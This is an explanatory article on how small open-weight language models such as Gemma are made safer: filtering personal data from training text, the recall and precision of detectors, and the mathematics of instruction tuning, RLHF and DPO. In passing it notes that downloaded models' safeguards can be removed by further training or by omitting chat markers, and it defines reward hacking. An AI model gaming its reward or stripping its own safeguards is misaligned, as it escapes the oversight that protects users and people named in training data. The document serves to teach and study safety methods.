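# Safety training of small open-weight language models: removing personal data, instruction tuning and human feedback

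## What small open-weight models are and how they are trained

Small open-weight language models are text-generating programs that anyone can download and run on a phone, a laptop or a single graphics card. Google DeepMind's Gemma family is among the best known. Companies that publish such models and call them responsible usually cite two measures. Before training, automated tools remove personal data (information relating to an identifiable person) from the training text. Later, people write example answers and judge the model's answers, and further training on this material teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

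Given a stretch of text, a language model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a single digit. The Gemma 4 models, released in April 2026, have a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). To produce an answer, the program picks one of the probable tokens, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that the calculation uses, and training sets their values. They are not a searchable copy of the training text, so nobody can open the file and delete the sentence about a particular person. This makes it much easier to deal with personal data before training than after.

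There is no agreed limit for "small". About 20 billion parameters is a workable one, because memory largely decides which machines can run a model. In the usual 16-bit format each parameter takes up two bytes, so 12 billion parameters need 24 gigabytes, more than most laptops can spare. Quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, brings that below 8. Google DeepMind gives these figures for the Gemma 4 models:

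| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2.3 billion effective | 4.6 GB | 0.8 GB |
| E4B | 4.5 billion effective | 9.0 GB | 2.3 GB |
| 12B | 12 billion | 24.0 GB | 7.65 GB |
| 26B-A4B | 26 billion, 3.8 billion active | 52.0 GB | 16.2 GB |
| 31B | 31 billion | 64.0 GB | 19.2 GB |

According to the Gemma 4 model card, the two smallest models carry large tables used only for quick lookups, and the "effective" parameter count leaves these out. Counting the tables, E2B has 5.1 billion parameters. The 26B model uses only 3.8 billion of its parameters for any one token, which makes it fast, though a machine normally still has to store the rest. The 26B and 31B models are above the 20-billion line, but they belong to the same family and were trained in much the same way. In Google DeepMind's own benchmarks, E2B roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter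 Gemma 3 from March 2025.

*Beyond the binary*, a report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, defines an open-weight system as one whose parameters are freely available for download and adaptation. The developer may still keep the training text private. Google DeepMind, for example, describes Gemma's training text only by broad category, so outsiders can examine the finished model but cannot search the text for what the filters missed.

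Farabet and Lacombe (2026) report in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that Google's open-weight Gemma models have been downloaded over one billion times and that other developers have published over 100,000 variants. The download figure is at best a rough guide to how many people use the models, since one person may download a model fifty times and one download may serve thousands of people. According to TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads*, Google did not break the figure down by model, year or platform, and one of its engineers said it excludes the copies in Android and Chrome. Alibaba claims three billion downloads for its Qwen family.

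### From web page to released model

To illustrate the stages, suppose that a village choir's web page lists its members and gives Joan Petty's home telephone number as 555 0142. She is a private person and does not know that language models are trained on pages like this.

Developers begin by collecting text. For Gemma 4, this included web documents in more than 140 languages, code, mathematical writing and other material up to January 2025, along with images and audio. Developers then filter the data. Google DeepMind reports using automated techniques to remove "certain personal information and other sensitive data", but the model card does not specify which kinds. At this stage, before the model has learned anything, a developer can delete or mask personal data, discard harmful passages and remove repeated copies of the same page. A tool that recognises the format of telephone numbers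 might replace Joan's number with a placeholder and leave the rest of the choir page alone, which is called redaction. The tool might also miss the number, for example if the webmaster wrote it out in words.

Pre-training is the next stage, and the longest. The training program gives the model a passage from the collection, and the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. This is repeated across the whole collection. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says the model with 1 billion parameters was trained on 2 trillion tokens and the one with 27 billion on 14 trillion. Gemma 3 also learned by distillation, in which a larger "teacher" model supplied its probabilities for a sample of possible next tokens and the small model was trained to match them.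 The company says only that pre-training for Gemma 4 was similar.

If Joan's number got past the filter, this is where the model can pick it up. Gemma's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, splits numbers into single digits, so the model has to predict seven digits in a row, and the probability of the full number is the product of seven probabilities:

P(number) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

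Here each p is the probability of the correct digit given the text of the choir page before it. A model that has learned nothing about Joan gives each correct digit about a one in ten chance, so the whole number has about a one in ten million chance. If training has raised the probability of each digit to 0.9, the probability of the whole number is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. Real models fall anywhere between these two cases, and developers use audits to measure how often they reproduce their training text. To make a model safer during pre-training itself, a developer can use a training method that puts a mathematical limit on how much any single example can change the model.

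The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer requests. Given a request for a cake recipe, it may continue with comments from other readers, because these often follow such requests on the web.

Instruction tuning turns the base model into something like an assistant. The developer trains it further on example requests paired with good answers, using special markers to separate the user's turn from the model's. For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind used a large instruction-tuned model as the teacher. It also filtered the instruction-tuning data, removing duplicates and examples that contained certain personal information, unsafe or toxic answers, or the model misidentifying itself. Developers can train for safety at this stage by including examples in which the right answer is a refusal or a careful reply to a sensitive question. For example, if a user asks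 for Joan Petty's home number, the example answer explains that the assistant does not give out private people's contact details.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. People compare the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind used reward models based on human feedback, together with automatic rewards for code that runs and correct mathematics. It states that it used both supervised fine-tuning (another name for instruction tuning) and RLHF to steer the model away from undesirable behaviour, and its Gemma 4 report describes a similar approach. A developer can address safety at this stage by having the people who compare answers mark down harmful ones, as well as needless refusals. If they prefer the answer that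 keeps Joan's number private, the model will give that kind of answer more often. But instruction tuning and RLHF act on how the model responds to requests and do not aim to erase the number, so the model may still give its digits a high probability when somebody supplies the opening lines of the choir page.

The last step is release. The developer can test the model thoroughly first and hold it back if the results are bad. This matters more than it would for a hosted product because, as Google DeepMind notes, releasing weights is irreversible. The developer can also choose which versions to publish. Google DeepMind publishes each Gemma 4 model both with and without instruction tuning, so anyone can download the base model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. If the base model contains Joan's number, the refusals of the instruction-tuned version do not protect her.

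### What open weights change

Most people use language models as a hosted service. They type into a website or an app, which sends the text to the company's computers and returns an answer. The company can screen the request before the model receives it and the answer before the user does. It can also look for patterns of misuse, close accounts, and quickly change or withdraw the model. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers layer safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring after deployment, so that one can catch what another misses. According to the same update, sophisticated attackers still get past safeguards about half of the time when they have ten attempts.

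By default, a downloaded model has only the safeguards it learned in training. The developer does not see users' requests and cannot recall the copies. If Joan discovered that a hosted assistant was handing out her phone number, the company could block the number the same afternoon. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a corrected version, but existing copies would not change. The Centre for Future Generations also warns that users can train a model further to get around its built-in safeguards. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* says the 2026 edition of the Bengio report found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

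In March 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that it had not yet received any reports of malicious use of Gemma. That may well have been accurate, but the company cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, so it would not necessarily hear of malicious use.

The lack of oversight is closely tied to what people like about these models. Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2* presents a medical model, built on Gemma 4, whose E4B version can run entirely offline on a phone or tablet at the point of care. A rural clinic can therefore use it without sending patient records to anyone. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* mentions both significant advantages for research and industry and safeguards that are easier to remove. One advantage for research is that outsiders can run their own safety experiments on the actual weights.

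So the protection has to be in the weights, or whoever deploys the model has to add it. The most common addition is a safety classifier, a separate model that estimates the probability that a request or an answer breaks a given rule. The application blocks whatever scores above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text. In *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced Google's version, ShieldGemma, built on Gemma 2 to check both a model's input and its output. It covers hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, and came in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They recommended the smallest for live use and the larger two where speed matters less.

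Running a separate classifier adds a modest load on a server. On a phone, a 2-billion-parameter classifier alongside a 2.3-billion-parameter model could nearly double the memory needed, and it adds computation to every exchange. Classifiers are therefore hardest to fit on the devices where small models are most attractive. A classifier also works only while it is switched on, and a person who runs the model at home to misuse it will not install one.

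Google DeepMind acknowledges this division of labour in the Gemma 4 report, which calls for a "system-level approach", encourages developers to configure safeguards for their own products, and strongly encourages them to follow local privacy regulations. The company can do little more than encourage once copies are on other people's machines. It ran its own safety tests on Gemma 4 without any filters around the model, which was the right choice because many people will run it that way.

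### Two separate aims

Removing personal data and training a model to refuse are often both described as safety measures, but they protect different people from different things. Filtering protects people who appear in the training text. Joan may never use a language model, but it is still in her interest that no model reveals her number. Safety tuning, the part of instruction tuning and RLHF that deals with harmful and sensitive requests, protects users and anyone they might hurt with the answers. The privacy of the clinic's patients depends on neither measure, because the model runs locally and their records stay on the tablet.

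Safety tuning and the protection of personal data overlap. Google DeepMind's list of things Gemma 3 should not do included revealing identifying information that can lead to harm, such as Social Security numbers, so safety tuning was partly responsible for protecting personal data. The corresponding list for Gemma 4 has five entries, from child sexual abuse material to harassment, and no longer includes identifying information. Google DeepMind discusses personal data under filtering instead. The original ShieldGemma's four categories don't cover it either, so a deployer who adds only that classifier does little to protect Joan's personal data.

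A refusal also protects Joan Petty less than deleting her number from the training data. The refusal has to work however a user words the request, and it has to survive any changes later owners make to the weights. If the filter removed every copy of her number, a clever prompt or further training has nothing to bring out, in the base model or any other version. But a model whose training data never mentioned her could still write her a threatening letter if a user gave it her name and asked for one.

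## How personal data is found and removed before training

Training data can run to trillions of words, too many for people to check for personal data, so developers use software. They leave out some sources, discard repeated pages and search the remaining text for personal data. Then they either mask each detail they find or drop the page. Many developers describe this process in only a sentence or two. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) give one of the fuller accounts in *Dolma*, which explains how they cleaned the corpus of the same name, three trillion tokens of English text from the Allen Institute for AI. They also released the data and the software, so anyone can check what the filters missed.

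### Leaving out sources and repeated pages

Leaving out a whole site avoids relying on a detection tool that might miss personal data, but it also loses everything else on the site. For the part of Dolma that comes from Reddit, Soldaini and colleagues excluded 26,123 forums that were banned or carried adult material, along with any post its author had deleted. The list of forums was probably not drawn up with privacy in mind, but excluding deleted posts protects people who regret something they wrote. Google's policy working paper *Generative AI and Privacy* (2024) gives fraudulent websites and machine-generated spam as examples of what to filter out before training.

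Filters for text quality can also remove personal data by accident. One of Dolma's rules drops any paragraph that does not end in punctuation, which removes many menus and page headers. It would also remove a line like "Joan Petty, alto, 555 0142".

Deduplication, the removal of repeated copies, comes early because it leaves fewer pages to search for personal data. For Dolma's web text, the software first dropped pages whose web address it had already seen, which removed 53.2 percent of the documents. It then dropped exact copies under other addresses, which removed 14.9 percent of the remaining documents, and at the end it removed repeated paragraphs. Exact matching misses pages that differ by a word or a date, so some developers add fuzzy matching. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a far larger model than any Gemma, reports that the developer, Reflection, started with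 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. Fuzzy matching then removed about half of the tokens in the text that Reflection had classified as English or technical.

Google counts deduplication among its ways of using less personal data, because a model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data. Deduplication also helps when detection fails. A pattern-matching tool treats identical text identically, so if it misses Joan's number on one copy of the choir page, it misses it on all forty, but deduplication leaves only one of those copies. If the number also appears in a parish newsletter and an old telephone directory, deduplication won't remove it from them, because those are different pages.

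### Searching by pattern

The simplest detector is a regular expression, a pattern that describes the format of a piece of text. The pattern for an e-mail address, for example, is a run of characters, an @ sign, more characters, a full stop and a short ending. Software can check text against such patterns very quickly. Soldaini and colleagues used them to look for e-mail addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet), because regular expressions find these three with high precision. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched ten training corpora for the same three. They were chosen because they are easy to find. A home address or a diagnosis can do a person more harm than an IP address, but neither has a fixed format that a regular expression could match.

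Even for data with a fixed format, what a search finds depends heavily on how the developer writes the pattern. *mOSCAR* (2024), which describes a multilingual corpus of text and images, includes the patterns used to find personal data. As printed, the e-mail pattern accepts joan@example.com but rejects joan@example.co.uk, because it allows only one full stop after the @ sign. The payment card pattern requires an unbroken run of digits, so it misses a card number written in groups of four. The telephone pattern accepts Joan's 555 0142, but also 2019-2024 and any five-digit number. The passport pattern accepts any string of six to fifteen capital letters and digits, including LONDON.

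Patterns also can't find a name unless someone lists it in advance. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares four detectors on a sample program that turns résumés into profiles. Patterns alone caught 88.9 percent of the personal data but missed every unlisted name.

### Recognisers that use context

Developers find names and places with a named-entity recogniser, a usually small model trained on text in which the names are already marked. For each token, it calculates the probability that the token belongs to a person's name, a place or some other category, and the software marks tokens that score above a threshold. The recogniser uses the surrounding words, so a good one can tell the "Petty" in "Joan Petty sings alto" from the one in "petty cash". Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, combines a recogniser with pattern matching.

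Context also helps identify numbers. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, describe a detector they built at Cisco with only 141 million parameters. They usually accept an e-mail address on its format alone, but they count an ambiguous string of digits as a bank account number only if the text also mentions something like banking or payments. One part of the detector estimates which of twelve kinds of identifier a text contains, and another marks where they are. The software discards any mark whose kind the first part did not find. Because this check removes many false hits, the second part can use a lower threshold and find more identifiers. All twelve kinds are structured identifiers such as card and passport numbers, so a developer would need another recogniser for names.

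Soldaini and colleagues ruled out Presidio because they considered it impractical for a corpus of Dolma's size. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Presidio took about 38 milliseconds per text. At that rate, Dolma's 3.7 billion web pages would take roughly 39,000 hours of processor time, or eight and a half days on a machine that processes 192 pages at once. Web pages and résumés differ in length, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Still, running a recogniser like Presidio looks feasible for a company that trains models on thousands of chips, if it is willing to pay for the processing.

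### Masking the detail or dropping the page

Once a tool has found personal data, the developer has to choose between redacting it and dropping the whole document. Soldaini and colleagues based this choice on the number of matches. If a web page had five or fewer, they replaced each one with a placeholder naming its type, and if it had more, they dropped the page. This makes sense because a page with that many contact details is often a directory. They dropped Reddit posts with even one match because the posts are short.

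These rules affected very little text. Soldaini and colleagues masked details in 0.02 percent of documents and dropped 0.001 percent. Applied to the 3.7 billion web pages in the finished corpus, those rates would mean about 750,000 pages masked and 37,000 dropped. Masking one page in 5,000 seems low for the web, where contact details are common. Perhaps the punctuation rule had already removed many of them, or perhaps the patterns missed a lot. We can't tell which from the percentages, because they count only what the patterns found.

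*GlotCC* (2024), which presents a web corpus for minority languages, replaces e-mail addresses and public IP addresses but leaves telephone numbers alone, because patterns for telephone numbers match too much other text. It uses the procedure in DataTrove, an open-source library, and refers readers to FineWeb, a large web corpus, for details. *The German Commons* (2025) uses Presidio as well as patterns. Its corpus has 154 billion tokens, about a twentieth of Dolma's, which makes a slower tool more practical. Code needs its own treatment, because programmers leave passwords and access keys in it. *SantaCoder* (2023), which describes a small model for writing code, uses patterns to find e-mail and IP addresses. StarCoder, the model's successor, came with a trained recogniser called StarPII. For the code in Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues also ran a program that looks for passwords and keys,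 and dropped every file in which it found one.

| Account | Looks for | Method | After a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldaini and colleagues, on Dolma's web pages | E-mail, telephone, IP addresses | Patterns | Masks up to five, drops pages with more |
| *GlotCC* | E-mail, public IP addresses | Patterns | Substitutes a dummy address |
| *The German Commons* | E-mail, telephone, IP and web addresses, payment cards, bank accounts | Patterns and Presidio | Substitutes generic text |
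| *SantaCoder* | E-mail and IP addresses in code | Patterns | Substitutes a random example.com address for e-mail |
| Google DeepMind, on Gemma 4 | "Certain personal information" | Automated, otherwise unspecified | Unspecified |

None of the first four filters looks for people's names, and Gemma's may or may not. Google (2024) used the same vague phrase in the Gemma 2 model card, but further down described the data simply as "filtered for removal of PII" (personally identifiable information). A reader who saw only that line might reasonably think all PII had been removed.

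Gemma is not unusual in this. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Korean company SKT, has one sentence on the subject, which mentions an "internal PII masking pipeline" for text the company collected itself. The sentence does not cover the public corpora SKT also trained on.

### Details that identify a person in combination

Removing every e-mail address and telephone number can still leave a person easy to identify. Suppose the choir's website also carries this notice:

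> To send Joan a card, write to secretary@example.org. She has run the post office in Little Thornby since 1998 and is in hospital with Wilson's disease.

Suppose a text contains a secretary's e-mail address and also gives Joan's first name, her job, her village (Little Thornby) and her illness (Wilson's disease). Pattern matching finds the e-mail address but leaves all the details about Joan. If the disease affects one person in 30,000 and the village has 600 residents, the expected number of cases there is 600 ÷ 30,000, or 0.02. If the village has one case, it very probably has only one, so the village and the illness are enough to identify Joan without her name.

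A recogniser might also mask "Joan" and "Little Thornby". A model trained on the masked notice could not then connect the illness with her name. But anyone local who reads "has run the post office since 1998" on a page from the village choir would still know who she is. To protect her fully, the tool would also have to treat the job and the illness as personal data, and recognise that they are about the same woman.

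*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detectors, sorts personal data by sensitivity. Medical information is in the highest tier, while a city or a job title is in the lowest because it identifies someone only when combined with other details. Masking everything in the lowest tier would remove every city name from the corpus, but masking nothing in it would leave Joan's village in place. *RedactionBench* (2026) makes a similar point about confidential documents, where the details of a quarterly financial report may be harmless until a heading marks them as internal.

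### How much the detectors miss

Researchers usually score detectors on text in which somebody has already marked the personal data. Recall is the share of the marked items that the tool finds. Precision is the share of its hits that are correct. A tool can do well on one and badly on the other. In *PIIBench* (2026), a benchmark that combines existing datasets, about 70 percent of one system's hits were correct, but it found only 2 percent of the items. The F1 score combines the two measures and is low if either is low:

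F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Vats and colleagues tested five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. The last column covers their most sensitive tier, which includes health, religion, ethnicity, criminal offences and dates of birth.

| Detector | F1, all types | Recall, most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.07 |
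| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.77 |

Presidio also found only 2 percent of partial details, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, while GPT-4.1 found 78 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84 percent. The comparison penalizes tools like Presidio for missing types of data they don't look for, but a developer who relied on Presidio would still leave that data in the corpus. The two large models may look better than they are because, as Vats and colleagues acknowledge, invented records tend to state things plainly ("Religion: Catholic"). They are also far too expensive to run on billions of pages. Cost was the main reason Vats and colleagues tested 1,000 of more than 13,000 records. A developer can instead use a large model to label examples and then train a small detector on them,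 as Hsu and Berlin did with 1.12 million examples.

Detection results for the same kind of data vary widely between papers. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), rule-based detection achieved an F1 score of 100 percent for e-mail addresses, 95.5 percent for bank cards and 88.0 percent for a Russian tax number. Presidio detected all the personal data in *Redacting Personal Data*, but in *PIIBench* it scored 13 percent for e-mail addresses and zero for credit cards. Its overall score in *PIIBench* was 0.14, the best of any system.

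Part of the explanation is scoring, since *PIIBench* gives credit only when the tool marks exactly the right characters and assigns the right type. Another part is disagreement over what counts as personal data. Hsu and Berlin had GPT-5 Mini relabel a well-known dataset, and for five kinds of number it rejected between 59 and 86 percent of the original labels. One rejected label marked a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", where nothing indicates a passport. In a second dataset, the model added labels for many IP addresses that the original labels had treated only as part of a web address. The new labels are also open to dispute, since two other models that Hsu and Berlin had check a sample of the rejected labels agreed with the rejections only about 70 percent of the time.

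Personal data is harder to detect across several languages because names and official numbers take different forms in different countries. Presidio's pattern for social security numbers, for example, covers only American ones. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) reports results for 13 combinations of language and country. The best system, a hybrid, found 60.5 percent of the personal data, so it missed about two items in five. GPT-4o without any special training found 43.7 percent, and conventional recognisers found 36.2 percent. The researchers note that the comparison is uneven because the conventional recognisers detect only broad categories such as person and place. In the test by Vats and colleagues, the two large models led in all 25 languages, while Gemma 4's training text covers more than 140.

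None of these figures measures a filter's recall on a real training corpus. Measuring recall would require marking all the personal data in a large sample by hand, including what the filter missed. *What's In My Big Data?* examined up to 100 hits of each type in each corpus, which is much less work but measures only precision.

Very good recall still leaves a lot behind at this scale. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million telephone numbers and a filter finds 95 percent of them:

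100,000,000 × (1 − 0.95) = 5,000,000

Five million numbers go into training. The chance that the filter removes every copy of a person's number can be lower than 95 percent. If the number appears on ten pages and the filter has an independent 95 percent chance of catching it on each, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. In practice the chances are not independent, because a filter that misses a format once will miss it again.

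False hits add up in the same way. Suppose the corpus also contains ten billion other strings of digits and the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of them. The filter would then mask 100 million prices, dates and measurements along with 95 million telephone numbers, so more than half of its redactions would be mistakes.

### Why developers filter only some of it

Such mistakes are Google's main argument for partial filtering. In its working paper, Google describes an identifier it considered removing until it found that the same format matched the four coordinates of a two-dimensional box. Deleting these coordinates could have made the model worse at numbers and geometry. Google does not name the identifier or report a measurement, but the problem is familiar. For example, an IP address pattern also matches some software version numbers, and replacing one of those in an installation script could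 break the script.

Mistaken redactions are hard to undo. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined which redactions in 1,000 mathematics tutoring transcripts had hidden ordinary numbers. The original transcripts were no longer available for privacy reasons, so a language model had to judge from the context. A developer who keeps only the masked text has the same problem if the filter removed too much.

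Names raise a different objection, because a recogniser that masked every name would remove Marie Curie from the history of physics as well as Joan Petty from the choir page. Google argues that a model needs names to write accurately about public events, and that it can be difficult or impossible to tell automatically whether a person is alive, whether a text is fact or fiction, or even whether a word is a name. It concludes that filters make sense in some cases, such as for identity documents and payment cards.

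There is little evidence on how filtering affects a model's abilities. Soldaini and colleagues trained test models of 1.2 billion parameters and found no difference in performance between masking personal data and removing it. They expected this because so little text was affected, so the result is almost no evidence of what would happen if a developer removed names.

In its paper, Google also asks policymakers not to use privacy law to restrict training on public data, so it has an interest in making thorough filtering look harmful. Its objections to removing all names are still convincing, and the error rates above support them. Its recommendation to concentrate privacy controls on the finished product is less convincing, at least for Gemma. Google can make Gemini, which it runs itself, withhold answers about private people, but it has no such control over downloaded copies of Gemma. Google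 also acknowledges that removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model is an unsolved research problem.

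## How instruction tuning and human feedback shape a model's answers

The base model can learn any personal data that gets past the filters. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback come later and change how likely the model is to give one answer rather than another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps used to train InstructGPT, a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and a forerunner of ChatGPT. Many developers still follow these steps in some form.

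OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for tuning GPT-3. It first trained the model on good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to prompts from a set of 33,000, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used another 31,000 prompts to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

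The gains in safety were smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it did not do significantly better on two tests of social bias. The 1.3-billion-parameter version was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size. One likely reason is that OpenAI prioritized helpfulness over avoiding harm when the two conflicted during training. InstructGPT is good evidence that human feedback changes a model's behaviour, but weak evidence that it teaches a model to refuse.

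### Training on example answers

Instruction tuning uses the same next-token prediction as pre-training, but developers normally count only the tokens of the answer. For a request x and an example answer with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training minimises this loss:

L = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

During instruction tuning, the model receives the request as input, but the loss counts only the tokens of the answer, because the aim is to teach the model to answer users, not to write like them. Suppose the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 2 percent. That token adds −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 90 percent, the token adds about 0.1.

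A safety example has the same form as any other. It might pair a request for Joan Petty's number with the answer "I can't give out a private person's number, but the choir's secretary may be able to pass on a message."

A good collection also needs requests that the model should answer. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a tuning recipe from the Allen Institute for AI and lists its data. About 111,000 of the 939,344 examples for instruction tuning concern safety or other reasons not to comply. They include harmful requests, both direct and disguised, and harmless requests of both kinds. One dataset, CoCoNot, also covers harmless requests that a model cannot properly fulfil, such as questions with missing information.

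Counting examples can overstate how much of the training concerns safety, because refusals are often short. In a batch with a 20-token refusal and a 380-token essay, the refusal makes up 5 percent of what the model learns from if every token counts equally, and half if every example does. Lambert and colleagues counted tokens equally because this generally gave better results in their early tests.

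*Gemma* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on the first Gemma models, warns that a tuned model will very likely write worse answers without the formatting markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The model learned to refuse requests in conversations that had these markers, and anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out.

Example answers show the model what to write, but not which of two flawed answers is worse. People can show this by comparing answers, and their comparisons are often easier to collect than answers written by experts, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

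### Learning a score from people's choices

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the instruction-tuned model, with a new final layer that produces a single number. It reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts a pair of scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) ÷ (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

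Suppose answer A declines to give Joan's number and scores 2.0, while answer B gives the seven digits and scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives an 82 percent chance that a rater prefers A. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.20, and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training moves them closer together by a larger amount.

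The percentage depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82 percent, so a high score means only that raters would probably prefer the answer to the alternatives, not that it is safe.

OpenAI showed each rater between four and nine answers at once to get more comparisons. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. Pairs of raters agreed about 73 percent of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training group with 72 percent accuracy and those of other raters with 70 percent, close to the rate at which raters agreed with each other.

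A single score cannot record who disagreed or why. If 60 percent of raters want the assistant to withhold Joan's number and 40 percent want it to answer, the best-fitting difference between the two answers' scores is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4. Training then favours the majority's answer, though less strongly than if everyone had agreed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than human values in general.

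### Raising the score without drifting too far

For the reinforcement learning step, OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Written out, the goal is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x, and π_ref is the same probability under the starting model, normally the instruction-tuned model. The first term is the average reward over the training requests and the model's own answers to them. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from the starting model. It is the average of log(π ÷ π_ref) over the answers the model now gives, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

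The penalty is needed because the reward model is only reliable on answers similar to those it learned from. Without it, training could push the language model towards strange text that happens to score well, a failure known as reward hacking. For example, if raters had mostly seen apologies in good refusals, the reward model might give an apology a high score as an answer to any question. The penalty also keeps the language model from giving the same few answers every time.

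This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

In words, multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(reward ÷ β), then divide by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best possible model, substitute π* into the objective. For any one request, the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part does not depend on what the model does. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*.

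Suppose the starting model refuses to give Joan's number 20 percent of the time. Refusing earns a reward of 1 and complying earns 0.

| β | Refusing | Complying | Refusals at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 × e² = 1.48 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 1.48 ÷ 2.28 = 65% |
| 0.25 | 0.2 × e⁴ = 10.92 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 10.92 ÷ 11.72 = 93% |

Always refusing would bring more reward but would take the model too far from its starting point. With β at 0.5, a model that always refuses gets an average reward of 1, minus a penalty of 0.5 × ln 5, about 0.8, for a score of 0.2. A model that does not change at all also scores 0.2, while the optimum scores 0.41.

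No finite reward reduces the probability of complying to zero. At β = 0.25 the model complies about 7 percent of the time, so a user who asks ten times has roughly an even chance of getting the number at least once, and nobody limits the number of attempts on a downloaded model. Getting compliance below one in a thousand would take a β of about 0.12, which would also loosen the constraint that keeps the rest of the model's behavior from drifting.

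Real training only approximates this optimum, because the model uses the same parameters for every request. The objective also covers only the requests used in training, so optimizing it won't necessarily make Joan's digits less likely after the opening lines of the choir page.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

PPO is expensive and often unstable, because the developer has to train several models and keep generating new answers. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts by taking the logarithm of the solution above and rearranging it to give the reward:

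r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to calculate, because it is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. The Bradley-Terry formula, however, needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same request, so Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. That leaves

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π(A | x) ÷ π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π(B | x) ÷ π_ref(B | x)))

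where σ(z) is short for 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)). Only the probabilities of the language model and its starting copy remain in the formula. DPO therefore takes a set of answer pairs, with A as the preferred answer in each, and trains the language model itself to minimise −log P(A preferred to B).

The earlier example, where β was 0.5, provides a check. The probability of refusing rose from 20 to 65 percent, which gives 0.5 × ln(0.65 ÷ 0.2), or 0.59. The probability of complying fell from 80 to 35 percent, which gives −0.41. The difference is 1.0, which matches the gap between the two rewards.

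Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order, and shrinks as the model learns the right order. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling the sentiment of a text, summarising and holding a dialogue.

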